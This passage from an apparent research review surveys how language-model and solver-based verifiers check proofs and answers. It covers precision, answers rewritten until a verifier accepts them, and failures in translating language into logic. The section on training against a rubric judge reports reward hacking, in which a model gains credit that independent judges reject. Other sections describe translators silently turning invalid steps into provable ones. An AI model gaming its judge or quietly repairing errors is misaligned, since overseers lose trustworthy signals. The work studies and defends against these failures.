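The average grade for critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ones, so they are weaker evidence than new grades from experts would be.

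Shao and colleagues then use the verifier to train a model that writes proofs. After each proof, the writer must criticise and score its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its own critique)

A perfect proof with an accurate critique scores 1. A proof that fails completely scores 0.24 if the writer correctly explains why it fails, and 0 if the writer claims it is complete. The writer therefore scores higher by admitting a mistake than by hiding it, and higher still by correcting it.

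As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to find, so the verifier needs new training data. The system writes many critiques of each new proof and has the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirms none of them, the system labels the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts, but if every critique misses a fault, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

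The final system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, according to expert graders. It started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 critiques of each proof, then rewrote the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses this loop of writing, checking and rewriting, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes Aletheia, which applies a similar loop to research mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* also shows that automatic grades can be unreliable. On one set of hard problems, the average automatic grade for DeepSeekMath-V2 was 73.8, about 12 points above the human rating, while a different scoring rule gave 57.7, about four points below it.

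In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 888 university-level proofs written by language models. They chose proofs on which an earlier verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, so the test is harder than everyday use. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the verifier's explanation also agreed well enough with an expert's.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for a good reason |
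|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but in about a quarter of those cases its explanation was inadequate. Someone using its critique to repair one of these proofs could easily have changed the wrong thing. Most of its errors on valid proofs came from treating harmless omissions or choices of notation as serious faults.

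Kong and colleagues also trained their own verifier from a 35-billion-parameter model. Before training, it rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs. Rewarding correct verdicts raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding good critiques as well raised it to 72.1%. The test had only 94 proofs, so the last two results differ by a few proofs at most. Their meta-verifier's task is easier than that of DeepSeek's because it can compare each critique with an expert's analysis.

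### What a step verifier can be taught

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematically how much data a step verifier needs in principle. The learner starts with a set *H* of candidate verifiers, each of which decides whether a step is valid, given the problem and the earlier steps. The paper assumes that one candidate always agrees with an expert. The learner receives solutions one at a time, predicts where the first wrong step is, and then sees the expert's answer.

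If accepting a wrong step is no worse than rejecting a correct one, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner eliminates at least half of the candidates, so it makes at most log₂|*H*| mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step can accept a step only if every remaining candidate does. It may then eliminate only one candidate per mistake, so it can make as many as |*H*| − 1 mistakes.

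Their general bound shows what happens between these extremes. For 1,024 candidates, it gives the following limits:

| Wrong steps the learner may accept while learning | Most mistakes of either kind |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

Permitting even one false acceptance can greatly reduce the training a verifier needs, but some tasks don't require this compromise. In a puzzle with unknown rules, the verifier can accept only moves it already knows are legal. Its only mistakes are then rejections of legal moves, and each one teaches it another legal move.

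A verifier that checks each step can make a weak generator much stronger. Suppose a model writes a correct next step half of the time. It will write 20 correct steps in a row about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier, the system can resample each step until one passes. Allowing 16 tries per step is enough to complete more than 99.9% of these 20-step solutions. If all 16 tries at a step fail, the system answers "I don't know".

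A learned verifier isn't perfect, but Balcan and colleagues bound the damage. Let *M*ₛ be the most wrong steps the verifier can accept while learning, *M*꜀ the most correct steps it can reject, and *ε* a chosen error level. With high probability, training produces a system that returns a wrong solution to at most this share of problems:

*ε* × *M*ₛ ÷ (*M*ₛ + *M*꜀)

With 1,024 candidates, one permitted false acceptance, up to 44 false rejections and *ε* = 10%, that is about 0.2%. The system may also answer "I don't know" to about 11% of problems, besides those where the generator is too weak. For 99% confidence, the main training set needs about 3,640 problems, and choosing the best version of the verifier requires more. In the 20-step example, an expert might have to label up to 320 proposed steps per problem. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, a complete list of them can replace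 the expert.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because nobody can show that a model could learn a perfect verifier. The expert also has to check that each step makes progress, because otherwise the system could fill a solution with true but useless statements.

Balcan and colleagues also prove that it matters where the training examples come from. After a verifier wrongly rejects a good step, the generator may start proposing steps it would never have proposed otherwise. Records made with a perfect verifier don't contain such steps, so a verifier trained only on those records may accept bad ones. Training on solutions produced under the verifier's own decisions avoids this problem.

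### The share of accepted answers that are correct

Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, depends on the generator as well as the verifier, as in the first section's example of 1,000 outputs. A formula gives the general rule.

Suppose a generator writes *N* answers and a share *p* of them are correct. The verifier accepts a share *r* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the wrong ones. It therefore accepts *prN* correct answers and (1 − *p*)*fN* wrong ones. Dividing the correct answers by the total gives

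share of accepted answers that are correct = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (*r* = 0.9) and 5% of incorrect ones (*f* = 0.05). If 20% of the answers it checks are correct, then 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.04), or 82%, of those it accepts are correct. On harder problems, where only 2% of the answers are correct, that share falls to 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049), or 27%. Raising it to 95% with the same *r* would require a false-acceptance rate of about 0.1%.

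The table applies the formula to measured rates from Kong and colleagues.

| Verifier | *r* | *f* | Accepted proofs that are correct if *p* = 20% | If *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical verifier above | 90% | 5% | 82% | 27% |
| Their trained verifier (94 proofs) | 79.4% | 15.0% | 57% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 (same 94 proofs) | 63.2% | 20.0% | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (888 proofs) | 96.4% | 62.1% | 28% | 3% |

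Real systems would probably do better, because these proofs were unusually hard to judge. But *p* is small when a system uses a verifier to tackle very hard problems.

Generating answers until one passes makes the system more likely to return something, but it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. On olympiad problems, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had their verifier choose among 16 proofs. Its choice was correct 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The version trained on human labels was correct only 33.2% of the time, because it accepted about 79% of all proofs when only 30% were correct.

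### Rewriting answers until a verifier accepts them

The formula also assumes that *f* stays constant. But *f* may change if a model rewrites an answer in response to the verifier's feedback, because the wrong answers that remain are those the verifier fails to detect.

An and colleagues tested this with the questions about long documents that they had used to measure ARc, AWS's solver-based checker. If a verifier didn't accept an answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 rewrote it using the verifier's feedback, up to ten times. Two of the judges used prompts from FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers stick to a source.

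| Verifier | Accepted at first | After one rewrite | After three | After ten | Unanswerable questions with an accepted answer (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc | 10.5% | 15.5% | 19.2% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three judges together | 23.8% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One judge | 42.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, first version | 38.7% | 93.1% | 99.2% | 100% | 14 |
| FACTS Grounding, second version | 53.6% | 93.1% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 14 |

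Some of the increase must be real improvement, since the feedback is meant to help the model correct its answers. The unanswerable questions give the clearest evidence of false acceptance. An and colleagues count every accepted answer to these questions as an error, although a rewritten answer saying that the document doesn't settle the matter would arguably deserve to pass.

They also had the verifiers check one another's final answers. The three judges accepted only about 56% of the answers that the single judge had approved. By the three judges' standard, about 43% of the answers that ARc accepted were false acceptances. The judges may have been wrong about many of these, but the result is a reason not to treat ARc's acceptance rate as a measure of correctness.

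ARc's feedback was more useful on policies from six businesses, whose formal rules people had already reviewed. There, the share of accepted answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. The type of verdict made a large difference to whether an answer eventually passed:

| First verdict | Answers accepted within five rounds |
|---|---|
| Invalid | 83.3% |
| Satisfiable | 68.8% |
| No translation | 40.0% |
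| Translation ambiguous | 24.6% |
| Impossible | 0% |

The two cases that come with a "satisfiable" verdict show the model which condition its answer left out. For the last three verdicts, the problem is often in the policy model, and rewriting the answer can't fix it. The rise to 46% shows that ARc's feedback is easy to act on, but it doesn't show how many of the new answers were correct, because ARc itself determined which ones passed.

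### Training against a judge

Optimising against a learned judge can cause it to accept outputs it should reject, and training involves far more optimisation than ten rewrites do. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and scientific questions, using one judge's verdicts on whether its answers met written criteria as the reward. Three stronger judges from different companies marked the same answers but were not used in training.

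With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the outside panel's score levelled off. At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check. On medical questions, the share of these criteria that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly given credit on only about 10% of all medical criteria, according to the panel's majority. Its accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor guide to its value as a training signal.

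A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did much better. On medical questions, the outside judges rejected 15% to 21% of the new credit it gave, and that share showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

But even a strong judge can only apply the criteria it has. In another comparison, judges with the criteria preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, and the preference reversed when judges didn't have the criteria. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise.

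### Defences

An outside judge can show that training has stopped helping, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses two judges from different model families, one of which never supplies the reward. Every 20 training steps, both score answers to questions of a kind not used in training. A widening gap between their scores is a warning sign. A judge that is always a little too generous produces a constant gap, so its bias doesn't distort the comparison.

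Separate judges may still share blind spots. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models disagreed on 616 of 4,052 judgements about financial reports, and human experts disagreed among themselves on 60% of those. Disagreement between judges is therefore a good reason to ask a person, but agreement is weaker evidence that a judgement is right, especially if the judges are copies of one model.

Kong and colleagues' results show that repeated passes by the same verifier share many of their errors. A single pass accepted 23% of invalid proofs, and requiring eight passes to agree lowered this to 15%. If the passes had erred independently, requiring agreement would have eliminated almost all invalid proofs, but the verifier would also have accepted only about a fifth of the valid ones.

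Another defence is decomposition, giving the judge one small part of an argument at a time. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Graph of Verification*, arrange an argument so that each part comes after the statements it depends on. A language model checks each part using only statements that have already passed, and stops at the first failure. An early error can therefore support a later step only if the model missed it.

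Splitting an argument into smaller parts makes an error easier to locate but creates more chances of a false alarm. Ordinary prose also doesn't divide neatly into single inferences, so Fang and colleagues check loosely written arguments a paragraph at a time and give the verifier all the earlier paragraphs that passed.

The evidence that checking each requirement separately improves accuracy is mixed. Splitting instructions into constraints helped NSVIF a lot, and Peng and colleagues found that judging several criteria at once saves effort but reduces accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found no clear difference between judging criteria separately and together on its medical and chemistry tests. An operator would have to test both approaches on their own task.

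Developers can also hold some checks out of training. *Rubric Dropout* hides a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model is trained against a changing list. This makes it harder for the model to exploit one badly written criterion, but it doesn't add missing criteria. *CARE* (2026) updates the rubric during training, rewriting criteria that have loopholes and adding missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs the rubric before training begins.

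A held-out check stays independent only while nobody optimises against it. If developers train 50 versions of a model and release the one that the outside judge scores highest, they have selected partly for that judge's mistakes. They then need another check, preferably one with human graders, to find out how good the chosen version is.

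## Where translation from language into logic fails

Feedback and training can lead a language-model judge to accept bad answers, but they can't make a solver accept an invalid argument. The solver's weak point is its input, the formulas that a language model usually writes. Suppose the premises are "All students have a library card" and "Bob has a library card". They don't entail that Bob is a student, so a solver given correct formulas won't prove it. But if the translator reverses the first premise to "Everyone with a library card is a student", the solver will prove that Bob is a student, and every step of the proof will be valid. Clark and Katz (2026) conclude in *FOL-Proof* that a solver moves the risk of wrong reasoning into translation rather than eliminating it.

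### Five ways to mistranslate a rule

The rules in this table come from a hypothetical shop.

| Mistake | Original rule | Formula, in words | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantifier scope | Not every item is returnable | No item is returnable | The verifier accepts "You can't return this" for every item |
| Lost negation | Customers who have not proved their identity can't get a refund | Customers who have proved their identity can't get a refund | It accepts a refusal to a customer who has proved their identity |
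| Missing exception | Sale items can't be returned unless they are faulty | Sale items can't be returned | It accepts a refusal to take back a faulty sale item |
| One concept split in two | Parcels over 20 kg go by courier | If *parcelWeight* is over 20, the parcel goes by courier (but the customer's facts use *packageWeight*) | It fails to accept "Your 25 kg parcel will go by courier" |
| Vague term made exact | Customers must report damage within a reasonable time | Customers must report damage within 7 days | It accepts "You are too late" on day eight |

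All five formulas are well formed, so the solver runs without an error message. A missing exception is especially easy to overlook because the formula may match its source sentence while the exception is pages away, as in the airline policy that ARc translated.

The split concept makes the verifier reject a correct answer here because it accepts only what has been proven. A verifier that accepts everything except proven violations would make the opposite error. If the rule banned parcels over 20 kg, this verifier would accept the 25 kg parcel, since nothing connects its weight to the ban.

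### Ambiguity and vagueness

A sentence is ambiguous if it has several legitimate readings. Clark and Katz give the example "Every student read a book", which can mean either of these:

- For every student there is a book that the student read.
- There is a book that every student read.

"Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that there is one book they all read. Both readings are exact, and the second entails the first, but not the reverse, because the students may have read different books. "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope" has at least four readings, because it is also unclear whether the teacher had the telescope or the students used it to see. Ambiguity is common even in the datasets that researchers use to test translators. In one audit that Clark and Katz cite, people found several legitimate readings for up to 48% of the sentences. A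 test that compares each translation with a single reference formula will therefore mark some legitimate translations as wrong.

"All sale items are not refundable" can mean that no sale items are refundable or that some aren't. Someone who knows what the author meant can choose the intended reading. If no such person is available, a cautious verifier can accept only answers that follow under every reading, so it would not confirm that a particular sale item is non-refundable.

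A term is vague if no reading of it has a sharp boundary. For example, no specific day separates a reasonable delay in reporting damage from an unreasonable one, and asking the author to choose between readings won't produce a cutoff.

Lawyers have long had to work with such terms. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of rules their open texture. He thought it unavoidable because the people who write a rule can't foresee every case, so even a term that seems exact may become unclear in a new one. He also saw a drawback in fixing a term's meaning completely in advance, because doing so decides future cases before anyone knows what they involve.

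A translator still has to do something with the word "reasonable". A threshold such as seven days changes the policy without telling anyone. A true-or-false variable such as *reportedInReasonableTime* keeps the policy's wording, but then a person or a language model has to set it for each customer, so the difficult judgement moves from the rules into the facts. Often a pair of rules works better:

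- If the customer reports the damage within 3 days, the report is in time.
- If the customer reports it after more than 30 days, the report is too late.

For a report on day ten, the solver can prove neither "in time" nor "too late", so the verdict is "undecided" and a person can review the case. Someone still has to choose the numbers 3 and 30, but people will probably disagree less about them than about a single cut-off.

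### FaithformBench

A translator that checks someone else's reasoning has to preserve mistakes. If a step is wrong, its formula should be wrong in the same way. Most tests of translators use only correct statements, so they can't show whether this happens. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested both kinds:

1. They took 1,179 mathematical solutions that experts had marked as free of errors, and extracted 12,784 steps from them.
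2. GPT-5.2 wrote an altered copy of each step, changing as little as possible while making the step invalid.
3. Eight translators turned the originals and the copies into Lean theorems.
4. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs, tried to prove each theorem and also tried to prove its negation. Lean checked the proofs.

A faithful translation of a valid step is true, and a faithful translation of an invalid step is false. Cornish and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a usable theorem can be unfaithful:

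- Error induction: the step is valid, but the theorem is false.
- Silent correction: the step is invalid, but the theorem is true.
- Semantic drift: the theorem is true or false as it should be, but it doesn't mean what the step means.

In a verifier, silent correction causes a false acceptance, while error induction only lowers recall. The test detects both reliably, because a Lean proof settles whether the theorem is true. It can't detect semantic drift. As Cornish and colleagues point out, a translator that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid step into "0 = 1" would get a perfect score. The test also misses errors whenever the prover can prove neither the theorem nor its negation. The prover was a small model with only two attempts per theorem, so the measured error rates are lower bounds.

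Three language-model judges found that, on average, 97.8% of the alterations made the steps invalid, as intended. People who reviewed a sample mostly agreed. Leaving out the doubtful cases changed no result by more than one percentage point.

Four of the translators were small models trained specifically to write Lean statements. All four silently corrected many of the invalid steps. Goedel was the best of the four at translating valid steps, but it also had the highest rate of silent correction on the three hardest of the four problem sets. It still had the best overall score of the four because it rarely failed to produce a usable theorem and rarely made a valid step false. A developer who chose among the four by overall score would therefore get the one most likely to silently correct an invalid step on those harder sets.

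The other four translators, Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, were general models. They made noticeably fewer silent corrections than the specialised ones, and Claude and Gemini scored better overall than Goedel on every problem set.

Cornish and colleagues think the specialised translators repair errors as a side effect of their training. Developers tune them to produce Lean that leads to correct proofs, and a false theorem has no proof. A model trained this way learns to write provable statements, which matches faithful translation only when the input is correct. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the general models are also much larger and were prompted, with examples, to translate false statements exactly as written.

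A second experiment on the specialised translators used a simple program to alter the steps, mostly by changing a number or swapping an operator. The share of altered steps that Goedel turned into provable theorems rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder problem sets. Cornish and colleagues suggest that cruder errors are easier for a strong model to notice and repair. The program also sometimes left a statement true, for example by changing "17 is odd" to "13 is odd", which may explain part of the rise.

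The individual cases are instructive, because most of them aren't corrections in the ordinary sense.

| Translator | Altered step | Theorem, in words | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | The translator restored the right answer |
| GPT-5.2 | The line segment is 12 units long (the right length is 13) | 12 = 12 | The line segment has disappeared |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(*n*² + 5*n* + 4) = 1/((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)) | The same equation, where *n* is a natural number | Lean rounds such divisions down, so both sides are 0 |
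| Kimina | If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right value is 45) | The same statement, where *x* is a natural number | No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an impossible premise entails everything |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Change = amount paid + total cost | If change = amount paid + total cost, then change = amount paid + total cost | The theorem assumes its own conclusion |

Only StepFun restored the right answer. The other four theorems still contain the wrong number or equation, so a reader who glances at them will think the error has survived. The change is elsewhere in the theorem, such as in the type of a variable or an added premise.

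In one example of error induction, the original step correctly stated that the cubes of a cubic equation's three solutions add up to 3. Herald, another specialised translator, kept the fact that the three numbers multiply to 1 but left out that they solve the equation. The prover refuted the resulting theorem with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 and whose cubes add up to −1.

### FOL-Proof

Clark and Katz check translations against readings that don't come from a language model. Their system, FOL-Proof, works like this:

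1. A language model translates a sentence into a formula.
2. A parser analyses the same sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar written by hand, and a second program lists the possible scopes of the quantifiers.
3. Fixed rules turn each reading into a formula.
4. The solver Z3 searches for a case in which the model's formula is true and the reading is false, or the reverse. If no such case exists, the two are equivalent, and FOL-Proof certifies the translation.
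5. If the search was complete and no reading matched, FOL-Proof rejects the translation. If the search was incomplete or Z3 ran out of time, it abstains.

For "Every student read a book", FOL-Proof would certify either of the two formulas given earlier, and would reject "Some student read every book".

To see how much this helps, Clark and Katz placed FOL-Proof between three translators and a simple reasoning program. The program answered a question only if FOL-Proof had certified a translation of the question and of every premise. The table compares this method with two others. One uses the first translation that runs, and the other uses certified translations where they exist and unchecked ones elsewhere. Each cell in the last three columns gives the share of questions answered, then the share of those answers that were right.

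| Dataset | Questions | Certified translations only | First translation that runs | Certified where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 20,058 | 25.5%, all right | 89.8%, 85.2% right | 89.8%, 88.0% right |
| RuleTaker | 19,021 | 70.2%, all right | 96.5%, 88.4% right | 96.6%, 96.1% right |
| PrOntoQA | 9,000 | 56.7%, all right | 51.9%, 98.6% right | 87.4%, all right |

With certified translations, the system gave more than 5,000 answers on each dataset without a mistake. That is strong evidence that certified translations are reliable for sentences of this kind, but the system left three quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. Coverage is low partly because one uncertified sentence blocks a whole question. If FOL-Proof had an independent 92% chance of certifying each sentence, it would certify every sentence in a 16-sentence problem only about 26% of the time. Better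 translators would help only up to a point. When Clark and Katz gave FOL-Proof the correct reference translations from ProofWriter, it still abstained on 22% of them, because the grammar search was incomplete or the grammar's rules didn't cover the sentence.

The tests use controlled English, with sentences such as "If something is rough and blue then it is warm". Clark and Katz also prepared conventions for each dataset, such as whether "the cat" is a name or a description. The fixed rules don't cover modal words such as "may" and "must", most expressions of time, or pronouns that refer back to earlier sentences. Refund policies use all three often, so FOL-Proof would probably abstain on much of their text.

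The competing methods were also weak. The translators and judges were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, all small and old. On 2,000 sentence-formula pairs, half of which contained one deliberate error, FOL-Proof made no mistakes. The best of the three judges accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. A current frontier model would surely do better, so the size of FOL-Proof's lead is weak evidence about the judges a company would use today.

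A certificate means that the formula matches a grammatical reading, which may not be the one the author intended. In another test, FOL-Proof accepted 42 translations of PrOntoQA sentences with the form "As are not B" as "Not every A is B". The grammar permits this reading, but people normally mean that no A is B. Clark and Katz note that their accuracy would be 100% if such cases counted as genuine ambiguity. They are still errors for a verifier, because if the rule is "Sale items are not refundable", a formula meaning "Not every sale item is refundable" doesn't establish whether a particular sale item is refundable.

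FOL-Proof can also help a language model repair a rejected translation. When told only to try again, the model produced a certifiable formula within three attempts in 4.8% of 500 cases. A short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%, and showing the model the formulas for the nearest readings raised it to 62.6%. The model still failed more than a third of the time, which is a little surprising because it mostly had to choose the right formula from those it was shown.

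### Other remedies

Every remedy compares the formula with something else, and its blind spots depend on what that is.

| Remedy | What it compares the formula with | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated translation | Other translations of the same text | A misreading that all the translators share |
| Back-translation | The original sentence, after a model turns the formula back into English | A wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence; an error that the second translation undoes |
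| Removing contradictory or ambiguous programs | The requirement that a question has exactly one answer | A wrong program that gives exactly one answer |
| Intermediate language with logical checks | The requirement that the rule can be both obeyed and broken | Almost every other change of meaning |
| Readings from a grammar | Every reading that the grammar and the fixed rules produce | A grammatical reading that the author didn't intend |
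| Human review | The reviewer's understanding of the text | An assumption or exception that the reviewer also forgot |

Repeated translation works well against random mistakes but not against shared ones. If the wording of 5% of sentences leads every translator to misread them in the same way, a rule that requires agreement, like the one in Amazon's ARc, will accept those misreadings however many translators it uses.

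Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Draft-and-Prune* that adding more translations to a majority vote soon adds little accuracy. On 230 questions from law-school admission tests, GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly with a single translation, 44.1% with a majority vote over five, and 44.6% with a vote over 20.

Draft-and-Prune adds a planning step and a filtering step to voting among translations. Before each translation, the model drafts a plan in English that lists the people and objects in the problem and how to express each condition. The plans vary from one attempt to the next, so the translations differ in substance. A solver then runs each translated program to find which answer options it allows. Draft-and-Prune discards programs that allow no options, which happens when their conditions contradict each other or every option. It also discards programs that allow several options, since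 they don't settle the question. The final answer is chosen by a vote among the remaining programs' answers.

With GPT-4 and 20 attempts, discarding programs raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. It made almost no difference on three easier datasets, where accuracy was already above 98%. Among newer models, which start from a much higher level, DeepSeek-R1 went from 83.0% with ordinary chain of thought to 93.8% with Draft-and-Prune, while Kimi K2.5 scored about 95.5% with either method. Even a perfect system would score only about 96%, because eight answers in the answer key are wrong and one question is attached to the wrong text, according to Ni and colleagues.

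Draft-and-Prune relies on multiple-choice questions having exactly one right answer. A verifier can use its check for contradictions, but can't discard a formula merely because it leaves an answer open, since the policy itself often leaves it open.

Even on multiple-choice questions, some mistranslations survive pruning. Ni and colleagues sorted 51 questions that GPT-4 still failed to answer correctly with Draft-and-Prune. In 19 cases the system discarded every program and gave no answer. In the other 32 it gave a wrong answer. In 16 of these, all the surviving programs were wrong, so comparing them could not have revealed the right answer. In the other 16, a correct program survived but was outvoted. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that systematic translation errors may persist.

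A program can run without being faithful to the text it translates. When GPT-4o could repair a crashing program up to three times instead of twice, the share of programs that ran rose from 97.4% to 97.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.7% to 36.5%. The drop may be partly due to chance, but there was no sign that the extra repair made the programs more faithful.

Back-translation is appealing because people can read the result, but it works poorly on ambiguous sentences such as "Every student read a book". If the formula claims that there is one book that they all read, a model may well turn it back into "Every student read a book". The two English sentences then match, which hides the difference in scope. A fixed template avoids this by printing the quantifiers in order, in clumsy but exact wording such as "there is a book such that every student read it".

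Clark and Katz tested several kinds of back-translation with their small models. In one, a model compared the original sentence with the back-translation clause by clause. With Qwen, this check accepted 97.7% of correct formulas and rejected 97.6% of altered ones on PrOntoQA, whose sentences are short. On longer sentences, with seven to ten predicates each, these figures fell to 59.1% and 68.4%. A stricter version translated the English back into logic and required the two formulas to be equivalent. It accepted only 4.9% of the correct formulas for the longer sentences, because an error in either translation was enough to fail the check.

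### NeuroNL2LTL

An intermediate language splits translation into a hard step and an easy one. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) does this for rules about the order of events. A language model first rewrites a requirement in restricted English, such as "always, if *p*, then eventually *q*". An ordinary program then converts this into temporal logic by replacing each keyword with its matching logical operator. If that program is correct, any change of meaning must have happened in the first step.

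With the intermediate language, 27.8% of the formulas had the same meaning as the reference formula, compared with 16.7% when a model wrote temporal logic directly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached about 15% when given five examples, but both are old models.

Before returning a formula, NeuroNL2LTL checks that at least one sequence of events satisfies it and at least one violates it. These checks catch rules that are contradictory or require nothing. Although 86.2% of the outputs were well formed and passed both checks, only about a third of those had the right meaning. Quansah and Bonnah report that parsing and the two checks together caught 28.4% of the errors. A rule with the wrong meaning, such as "Customers who have proved their identity can't get a refund", can pass both checks because a shop could obey it or break it.

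Quansah and Bonnah read 100 of the missed errors. Wrong scope was the most common kind, at 41%. For example, the model wrote "if (*p* until *q*), then *r*" where the reference had "*p* until (if *q*, then *r*)". Another 28% confused similar operators, such as "until" and "weak until", which differ in whether the awaited event has to happen. The rest included wrong or invented propositions. Some formulas counted as errors may be legitimate readings, because each requirement had only one reference formula.

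The intermediate language can also be ambiguous about scope. In Quansah and Bonnah's published conversion rules, "not *p* and *q*" could mean "(not *p*) and *q*" or "not (*p* and *q*)". Their software evidently uses brackets, since one of its repairs adds missing ones, but the example shows that restricted English is exact only if its grammar fixes the scope of every word.

### Human review and a logic textbook

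A person who understands the subject can catch errors that all the translators share, but this takes a lot of work. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 to translate a logic textbook into 85,000 lines of Lean. Reviewers with graduate training spent about six person-months on the result and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

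Many of the problems arose when a statement depended on a distant part of the textbook. For example, the textbook might state an assumption once for the rest of a chapter, and an agent translating a later theorem would miss it. Other translations were so loose that they were trivially true. When an agent inherited a wrong definition, it tended to work around it instead of correcting it, which made later translations unfaithful too.

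One definition included the rule for proving that everything has some property. The rule requires a proof of the property for an arbitrary object, meaning one about which the proof makes no assumptions. The textbook states the requirement that the object be arbitrary at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Without it, the rule would permit a step from "this number is even" to "every number is even". Lean accepted the definition because it checks whether a definition is well formed and cannot compare it with the textbook. Nobody noticed the mistake until an agent repeatedly failed to prove a later theorem and a person traced the failure to the missing requirement.

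Feng and colleagues then turned 327 items from the textbook into a test for other models. Each model received the text of an item, the Lean code for everything it depended on, and a template with the names to use. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, translated only 20.3% of the items successfully, even when they could compile their code and revise it over 20 turns. When the models had to translate a whole subsection at once, every model's pass rate fell below 10%.

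These figures somewhat underestimate the models, because the test counts a translation as right only if an automatic checker can show that it is equivalent to the reference, and the checker misses some equivalences. The leading laboratories have also released stronger models since. Still, most of the translations that compiled but failed had the right form but an expression that didn't match the reference, an error a compiler can't find.

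Claude Opus 4.6 had the most trouble with items that relied on a figure or informal notation, and did better on short items and items that introduced a named object. A company that wants to formalise a policy could therefore rewrite it first, replacing tables and diagrams with plain sentences and putting each exception next to the rule it limits.

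## What a valid proof leaves unchecked

Even when every formula means exactly what its source means, a valid proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises can still be false, the specification can leave out something important, and the world the formulas describe can differ from the one in which the program or robot operates. A valid chain of thought can also mislead because the model may not have reached its answer by the steps it wrote down.

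### False premises

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) ran a reasoning program on a knowledge base about the safety of medicines. Its inferences included two dangerously wrong statements: that opioids are non-addictive and that beta-blockers, a group of heart drugs, are safe for people with asthma.

One overbroad premise is enough to produce a valid proof of a false conclusion. For example, someone might generalise from paracetamol, a painkiller that isn't addictive, and enter the premise "painkillers are not addictive". A solver that also has the premise "opioids are painkillers" will then produce a valid proof that opioids are not addictive.

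A language model knows enough about common drugs to catch many false premises. But language models contradict themselves, and an ordinary solver could use a single contradiction to prove anything, even that every drug is safe at any dose. Allen and colleagues therefore let the model supply facts inside a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't entail everything.

When their system needs to know whether a simple statement is true, it asks a language-model judge two separate questions: can it verify the statement, and can it refute it? It asks each question several times and takes a majority vote. The two answers together form the truth value:

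| Can the judge verify the statement? | Can the judge refute it? | Truth value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both true and false (a "glut") |
| No | No | Neither (a gap in the judge's knowledge) |

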